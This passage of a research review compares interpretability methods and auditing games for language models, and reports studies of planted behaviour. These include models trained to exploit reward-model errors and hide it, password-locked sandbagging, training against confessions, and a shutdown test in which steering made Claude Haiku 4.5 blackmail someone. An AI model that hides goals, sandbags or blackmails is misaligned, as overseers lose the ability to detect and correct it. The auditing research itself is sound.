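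They tested this on artificial data containing new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose concept A always occurs with B in training but with C in the test. A probe for A may have learned to rely partly on B. The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder, which computes feature strengths in one step, with a slower search for the best sparse combination for each input. Given the true dictionary, the slower search was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% against the linear probe's 83% for up to 500 concepts, but fell behind the probe as the number of concepts grew. Using the slower search with an SAE's dictionary didn't help much, so the researchers blame the dictionary.

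On eight real text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the slower method averaged 95.79%, the linear probe 95.62% and the SAE 94.63%. The slower method's lead of 0.17 percentage points over the probe has little practical value, and these tasks didn't involve shifted data. The result still matters because it shows that a sparse description of the same activations needn't reduce accuracy.

Better training has also helped SAEs a little. Narayanaswamy and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "...", so that the SAE would rely less on concepts that usually occur together. Scores on eight shifted datasets improved by 1.48% for one model and 2.4% for another, but probes on the raw activations still scored higher.

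### What a probe's win counts against

A linear probe is either a rival to mechanistic interpretability or one of its products, depending on how the field is defined. We can learn more from the experiments, because each comparison keeps some things the same and changes others.

In DeepMind's test, breaking the activation into named features didn't improve the classifier. Both methods read the same layer of the same model, so the test doesn't show whether reading internals is worthwhile. The result does count against the claim, made by many people in the field, that such features would help, and not just against one way of training SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues allow that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing.

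Crediting the probe's success to interpretability would require comparing it with a classifier that uses only the text. The DeepMind team reported no such comparison for harmful intent. Peng and colleagues summarise a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others that tested detectors on 500 concepts. Asking a language model whether a text contained the concept beat the SAE, as did logistic regression on activations. A probe may still be the better monitor in practice because it takes little extra compute. It reuses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas a second language model has to process the whole conversation.

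An engineer can use a probe as an alarm without learning anything about the model, and that kind of success supports Segerie's premise that most safety work can do without understanding. But researchers can also use the same kind of classifier to learn what a model's activations contain, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they looked at what activated their probe and found that it was responding to punctuation.

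The probe's advantage also depends on having the right labels. DeepMind trained its probe on 4,046 labelled prompts, and people could judge from the text whether each one was harmful. An auditor who suspects a new model of scheming has no comparable set of confirmed examples, and the model's honest and dishonest answers may look the same. A feature learned without labels would be most valuable in that case, but Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs are most likely to miss rare features, which are the kind the auditor needs.

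## Does working top-down do better than working bottom-up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that researchers should study AI models from the top down, and they recommend representation engineering. They write that it has already made models more honest, harder to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge, without anyone needing to understand the underlying mechanisms. As with the claims for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), we need to check which baseline the method beat, by how much, and whether the result held up. Hendrycks also co-wrote the three papers that supply most of the evidence.

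### Finding a direction for honesty

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced a basic recipe with three steps. To find a direction for honesty, a researcher would:

1. Run the same statements through the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Record the activations as the model processes each response, and subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one.
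3. Find the direction along which these differences vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method.

For a concept such as truth, the researcher instead asks the model how much of the concept a text contains and compares the model's activations across different texts. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

Suppose a toy model has two neurons and responds to three statements like this:

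| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5) | (2, 2) | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (9, 7) | (1, 1) | (8, 6) |
| 3 | (5, 8) | (1, 5) | (4, 3) |

The second neuron has a high value for statement 3 under either instruction, and the subtraction removes most of it. PCA starts by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences have in common, so the researchers reverse the sign of every other difference. That gives (−4, −3), (8, 6) and (−4, −3), which average to zero and lie on one line. The direction of that line, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.8, 0.6). PCA doesn't determine which end of the line is the honest one, so the researchers need a few labelled examples to decide.

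They can then use v in three ways on a new activation, such as a = (1, 2):

- **Reading:** v · a = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, a score for honesty.
- **Steering:** a + 5v = (5, 5), which raises the score to 7.
- **Removal:** a − (v · a)v = (−0.6, 0.8), which lowers the score to 0.

Zou and colleagues also tried two stronger ways to control a model. One runs each new input under both instructions and steers with the difference between the resulting activations, called a contrast vector. The other, LoRRA, trains small additions to the model's weights so that its activations shift without any intervention at run time.

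None of this identifies the components that produced the honesty signal. Wang and colleagues worked bottom-up, tracing GPT-2 small's choice of a name back through individual attention heads. Zou and colleagues consider such work too laborious, and doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. But redundancy doesn't rule out circuits. Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads are disabled, by tracing a circuit.

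### Honesty

The main test of honesty was TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. A model's standard score is the share of questions on which it assigns the highest probability to the correct answer. The table shows the results for two sizes of Llama 2.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
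| ActAdd, an earlier steering method | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed honesty direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Contrast vectors improved the larger model's score by 18.1 percentage points, but they needed more than three times as much computing power at run time. The fixed direction gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be truthful didn't help, but they don't give a score for that instruction alongside these methods.

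Reading the model's concept of truth worked better than steering with it. Reading picked the correct answer 55–59% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 66–70% in a 70-billion-parameter one, depending on the examples used to find the direction. A simple baseline, asking the model how true each answer was, scored 32% and 59%. In the 13-billion-parameter model the two methods were about equal, with reading at 50–54% and asking at 50%.

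Zou and colleagues' results show that the activations contain information about the right answer that the standard score misses. They conclude that the models often know the right answer and are being dishonest. But the standard score measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability as text, and a common misconception can be likely text even if the model has no intent to deceive.

The same paper used LoRRA to reduce immoral and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games. Across 30 games, the smaller model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward barely changed. The researchers also built a monitor for immoral behaviour, which reacted to the words "use the gun" even in harmless output. They acknowledge that the monitor may not reliably track intent.

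### Unlearning and circuit breakers

Top-down methods have their most competitive results in training, where researchers use activations to change the model permanently. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests models on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also introduced a method for removing such knowledge. For each dangerous topic, the researchers subtracted the activation for "You are an expert at" the topic from the activation for "You are a novice at" it. They then retrained the model to minimise a loss with two parts:

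loss = ‖a_new(hazardous) − (a_old(hazardous) + c·h)‖² + α‖a_new(ordinary) − a_old(ordinary)‖²

Here h is the novice-minus-expert direction, and c and α are constants. The first part pushes activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The researchers compared the method with three other unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model. Random guessing scores 25% on every multiple-choice test.

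| Method | General knowledge | Conversation (out of 10) | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% | 7.33 | 65.5% | 42.9% |
| LLMU | 45.2% | 1.00 | 59.5% | 38.2% |
| SSD | 41.5% | 5.48 | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| SCRUB | 53.7% | 7.09 | 45.2% | 38.4% |
| Novice direction | 57.0% | 7.20 | 29.3% | 24.9% |

This clearly beats the baselines. Linear probes on the retrained model's activations also recovered very little of the knowledge. But it is doubtful how much finding a meaningful direction contributed. The project's later method, RMU, pushes activations towards a fixed random direction, according to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). If a random direction is good enough, the method works by disrupting the model's activations on hazardous text, and researchers don't need to know how the model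 represents being a novice. Muhamed and colleagues' SAE-based method lowered accuracy on hazardous questions further than RMU did, although it left the knowledge in the weights.

Circuit breakers apply a similar idea to harmful answers. Despite the name, they don't involve circuits in the mechanistic sense. The researchers collect harmful responses and retrain the model so that its activations on them are at right angles to the original ones:

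loss = c₁ · ReLU(cos(a_old, a_new)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖a_new − a_old‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first part falls to zero once the activation has no component left in the original direction. Training starts with almost all the weight on the first part and gradually shifts it until the two parts count equally. If an attacker gets the retrained model to begin a harmful answer, the model's activations no longer support finishing it, so the output should turn into a refusal or nonsense. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it able to answer them if a jailbreak gets past the refusal.

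The researchers measured how often models complied with harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 38.1% | 8.05 |
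| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Adversarial training, which trains a model against a known attack, is a serious alternative to circuit breakers. It did better on the attack used in training, with 7.8% compliance versus 11.2%, but worse on most of the others. Later tests in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) suggest that some of the robustness claims for circuit breakers were too strong.

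Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, a probe that stops the model when its activations look harmful. They set the probe to raise about as many false alarms on ordinary conversations as circuit breakers did. On five of the tests, Mistral's average compliance fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network probe, and 11.2% with circuit breakers. The probes therefore provided most of the benefit without changing the model. However, the attackers didn't know about the probe, and one who did could try to evade it.

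### A head-to-head test

None of these studies compared top-down and bottom-up methods on the same task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on both detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. Potts, a co-author, has defended interpretability research against its critics.

The benchmark uses two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and reads or changes activations at two layers of each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE features. A language model wrote most of the examples. Each supervised method received 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

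The researchers scored detection by AUC, the measure that Smith and colleagues used for their probes. For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the answer. A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

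An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A rating of 0 on any count makes the score 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. Results depend heavily on steering strength, so the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
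|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model about the concept, or tells it to use the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns changes to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
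| SAE | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with labelled data | Uses the feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Applies PCA to differences, as Zou and colleagues did | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction that best separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. Its lead was larger on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07. ReFT-r1, a new method from the same researchers, scored 0.63 at one layer of that model and 0.40 at the other. Difference of means, the simplest top-down method, steered better than SAEs on 58.7% of concepts. But linear artificial tomography, the PCA method from *Representation Engineering*, steered slightly worse than SAEs and was only slightly better at detecting concepts.

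Wu and colleagues' set-up may have put the PCA recipe at a disadvantage. They paired activations at random, whereas Zou and colleagues got better results when the two members of a pair differed only in the concept. The benchmark also left out contrast vectors and LoRRA, which had produced the largest gains in honesty. The SAEs were at a disadvantage too, because their labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe single words and miss abstract ideas.

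A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering the model. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection and among the worst at steering, and choosing SAE features with labelled data greatly improved detection but not steering. Zou and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023 when they looked for a direction representing how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but its direction barely changed what the model wrote. A classifier can rely on anything that accompanies a concept, including things that have no effect on the output.

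### When steering backfires

An average score can also hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If steering moves six out of ten inputs by +2 and the other four by −1, the average is +0.8, which looks like a modest success.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, using a Llama and a Qwen model. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed. On several datasets, steering shifted that preference in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

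The format of the questions was part of the cause. The researchers had balanced the training data so that the target answer was A as often as B, yet the vector worked much better on some datasets when the target answer was A, and on others when it was B. Balancing the training data therefore isn't enough to fix the problem.

Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors under one prompt and used them under another. The vectors usually still worked, but less well. They worked best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That is a problem for safety, because developers would most want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

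Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict these failures on 36 similar datasets. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences agreed with their average, which is the steering vector. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), as do (1, 2) and (1, −2), but only the first two closely resemble that average. Steering was also more reliable when the vector clearly separated examples of the behaviour from examples without it.

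A developer could check both before using a vector. Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt gave noticeably different vectors, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no fixed vector will control them well.

### Newer comparisons

Results from 2026 have strengthened the case for both sides. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blamed the SAEs' poor AxBench scores partly on bad labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched each SAE feature with the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though below prompting.

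This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an engineer can find one for a given purpose. AxBench started with a concept and then looked for a feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that had a good match. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) improves steering by imitating prompts. *Representation Engineering*'s fixed direction pushes every token equally hard, but a prompt affects some tokens more than others. The newer method learns from successful prompts how strongly to push each token. It compares favourably with prompting, both on AxBench and when giving a model a persona. Prompting still does better on complex instructions, which a single direction can't represent.

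Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, studied a different weakness. If most examples of a concept are about one topic, the steering vector will also push the model towards that topic. Their method, CCS, compares the concept with several others and keeps only the directions along which the chosen concept varies more than the rest. When they made about 90% of the training examples come from one topic, CCS's AxBench score fell by 12%, compared with 46% for a similar method without this filter.

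They tested CCS on three models and four tasks. It beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations. The results for Gemma 2 9B are typical in one respect, which is that prompting won only on AxBench:

| Method | Truthfulness (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
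| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Representation engineering | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Even difference of means beat prompting on three of the four tasks here. But the researchers tuned each steering method separately for every concept, while the prompt was one short instruction. A developer who put the same effort into the prompt might narrow the gap. The AxBench scores aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' scores, because a different model judged the answers.

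### The two records compared

Top-down methods have more competitive results than bottom-up ones. Circuit breakers and the novice direction both beat established methods on tasks that matter for safety, and linear probes usually beat SAEs at classification. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is weaker for reading and steering than for training. A developer can usually change a model's behavior by prompting it, and only some of the 2026 methods work better than prompting. Steering may still be worthwhile where instructions are unreliable, such as when a user tries to override them.

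Top-down methods also require fewer resources. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each training example, so the 144 examples for each concept cost under one cent. Tracing a circuit by hand takes much more work, and Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the months that went into explaining how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Training an SAE takes a lot of computing power, but the SAE then provides a dictionary of features, including some for concepts that nobody thought to label.

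Practical use is harder to compare. Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other methods in Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that answered 0.8% of harmful requests on average and scored higher than the original on general tests. Several of them worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company, but these results don't show that customers rely on the model. Bottom-up teams have also adopted top-down tools. Anthropic's interpretability researchers routinely use probe directions alongside learned features, and Anthropic has steered Claude models to suppress their awareness of being tested.

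This overlap makes it misleading to treat the two approaches as competing explanations of how networks work. A steering vector, a probe and an SAE feature are all directions in a model's activations, and they differ mainly in how researchers find them. Barez and colleagues count steering as part of mechanistic interpretability, though they call it brittle and say that successful steering isn't a mechanistic explanation. Steering can change several features at once, or produce the right behaviour by an unintended route.

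Zou and colleagues proposed stricter tests for a direction. Besides checking that it predicts a concept and that steering with it changes behaviour, researchers can remove it to see whether performance drops, then restore it to see whether performance recovers. A direction that passed all four tests would clearly affect the model's performance, but explaining how the model computes and uses it would still require circuit tracing, which has so far worked mostly for narrow tasks.

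Knowing what later layers do can also help researchers choose where to steer. In the same set of research notes as Der and colleagues' work on averaged activations, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic describe two features that seemed to represent the colour green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. This was because the first feature connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for writing colour codes in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

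They then tested whether this information helped a language model pick, from several similar candidates, the feature that would change an answer. They scored each ranking from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last), so random rankings would average 0.5. The model averaged 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the later features. The improvement is small, and the test covered only ten groups of features.

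The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Of these features, only steering with that one made the model blackmail the person.

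## Can the tools find a hidden goal planted in a model?

In most tests so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for, such as a circuit for a particular task or a direction for a named concept. Amodei's "MRI for AI" would have to find problems that nobody has described in advance. Defenders of the field often cite auditing games, which come closer to testing this. One group trains a model to have a secret flaw, and a second group, the auditors, tries to find it with a given set of tools without being told what it is. The result is easy to score because the first group knows the answer, and the auditors can't pick a convenient example because they don't know what would count as one.

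### A model that exploits its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the best-known game. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. Reward models make mistakes, and the planted goal was to exploit them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training:

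1. The model trained on a large body of text that included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and some are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

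To win, an auditor has to discover that the model does whatever it expects reward models to score highly. Noticing chocolate in an odd place is not enough, because it is only one symptom of that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

### What did the sparse autoencoder contribute?

The critics reply that searching the training data also exposed the goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that interpretability tools had helped auditors win earlier games by tracing strange behaviour back to the training data. An SAE can do this if the same feature is active in the model's answer and in a training document that reveals the goal. But semantic search, which matches text by meaning rather than exact wording, can find that document without looking inside the model.

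Marks, the audit's first author, later agreed that semantic search was a good baseline. He saw this almost entirely as evidence about interpretability as a whole, because training data was easier to understand by other methods than he had realised.

Four teams are also too few to measure the value of one tool. If the tools made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the weakest tools. Isolating the SAE's contribution would take many audits by equally skilled auditors, with and without the SAE, and with and without the training data.

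Language model agents make that practical. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reran the game with agents in place of people. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. A developer has its own model's training data, but a real flaw may not come from any particular documents.

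Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE only on general text and gave agents different combinations of tools. Adding the SAE didn't reliably raise the agents' success rate in any combination. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that these quirks exploit known errors in reward models. An agent could find the chocolate quirk without the SAE by asking the model for a recipe.

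Searching the training data worked well when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that had only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the data from later training did worse, because they expected to find the cause in that data and spent most of their searches there.

### AuditBench

One planted goal can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

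The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of every model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
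| User sampling with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Writes the start of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

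The three best tools all use a helper, a second language model that writes many varied inputs. None of these tools reads the activations of the model being tested.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools. These were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts activations partway through the model into predictions of the next word) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

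| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of a white-box tool on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Also learning from confessions marked as bad | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Also learning from confessions marked as bad | −3.8 points |

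Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating those faults.

SAEs did help in some cases. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. It got ideas for what to ask from the SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 audits of the same model, and text completion and prefilling with a helper each succeeded in 15.

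An agent could also fail to use the right evidence when a tool produced it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might narrow it, which would make the results more favourable to SAEs. The gap also affected black-box tools. Agents given a plain text-completion tool never used it in two-thirds of their audits.

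The best tool, text completion with a helper, somewhat resembles searching the training data, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may well produce similar text when asked to continue a passage. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of audits, depending on how the model had learned not to confess. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations, and they mostly disappeared when those models had also learned from confessions marked as bad.

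### Telling sandbagging from honest failure

Sandbagging means hiding one's true abilities on a test. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous skills could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game built around this problem at the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. The game included honest models as well as sandbagging ones, so auditors could lose by being too suspicious.

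A red team prepared five models. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine them by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using linear probes. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
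| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing would have averaged two and a half. Their estimates were probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to catch a sandbagger.

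The red team trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to match the word probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless the prompt contained a password. Its wrong answers therefore looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes, and reading them did not reveal its hidden ability. The auditors reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was a copy of the small model that the auditors had been using as their trusted reference, with extra layers that made it larger but did nothing. The auditors expected a large model to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

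The linear probes did better than the transcripts. The auditors trained them to distinguish activations when a model was told to be honest from activations when it was told to be dishonest. Cedar scored high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But the double negatives also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. The auditors could see what was causing these false alarms but couldn't correct for them, so they had no good reason to trust the probes and gave them little weight, even though the probes were right about Cedar.

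Training was the most effective method. The auditors trained every model except Yew on a single correct solution to a test question, and Cedar's scores jumped. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Removing possible sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove it.

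After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers tried SAEs on Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features looked promising because they concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the original Llama's most active feature was for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped.

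### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produced the strongest recent result for reading a model's internals in an auditing game. An NLA describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of ordinary text, whereas an SAE produces features that someone has to interpret.

It does this with two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the activation:

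z = AV(h)

ĥ = AR(z)

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts it to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write explanations that lead to a small error. Nobody has to label what the activations mean. The researchers report how much better the reconstructions are than always guessing the average activation, h̄:

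share recovered = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that error is typical, and always guessing the average activation typically gives a squared error of 0.4, the reconstructor recovers 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80% of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs reached 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers learned to write garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the verbaliser's explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became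 only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations reflect something that affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. With this steering, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

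### The score on the hidden-goal game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor in the reward-model game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden goal in 12–15% of audits with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanation described this as a known bias of reward models.

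That is at least a fourfold improvement on a task where SAEs had failed, although the agent still missed the goal in at least 85% of audits. NLAs also helped agents that had all the training data, but not agents that had only the pretraining text, where a simple search already worked well. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of quirks an agent found.

Some features of the experiment favoured the NLA. The researchers placed it just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same planted goal had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the goal wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules had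 undervalued it.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. It might have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. This is a fair method, since real auditors could copy the target in the same way, but it makes the comparison with the SAE less equal and makes it less clear that the NLA succeeded by reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box that could infer more than the activation contains, so the best result in this game doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability under the narrow definition.

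*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe how further training had changed a model's activations. The NLAs could recover a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, but they were less successful when the training had made a model misaligned. In that case, their explanations contained so much recurring boilerplate that the auditing agent rarely included the misaligned behaviour in its final hypothesis.

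### Invented details

NLAs often produce false statements about the text a model is reading. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one produced the false claim that the text mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring words. Anyone can check these claims by comparing them with the text, but that comparison can't show whether a model suspects a trick.

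The reconstruction score helps only a little in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that a reconstruction can depend on the wording of a claim even when the claim is false.

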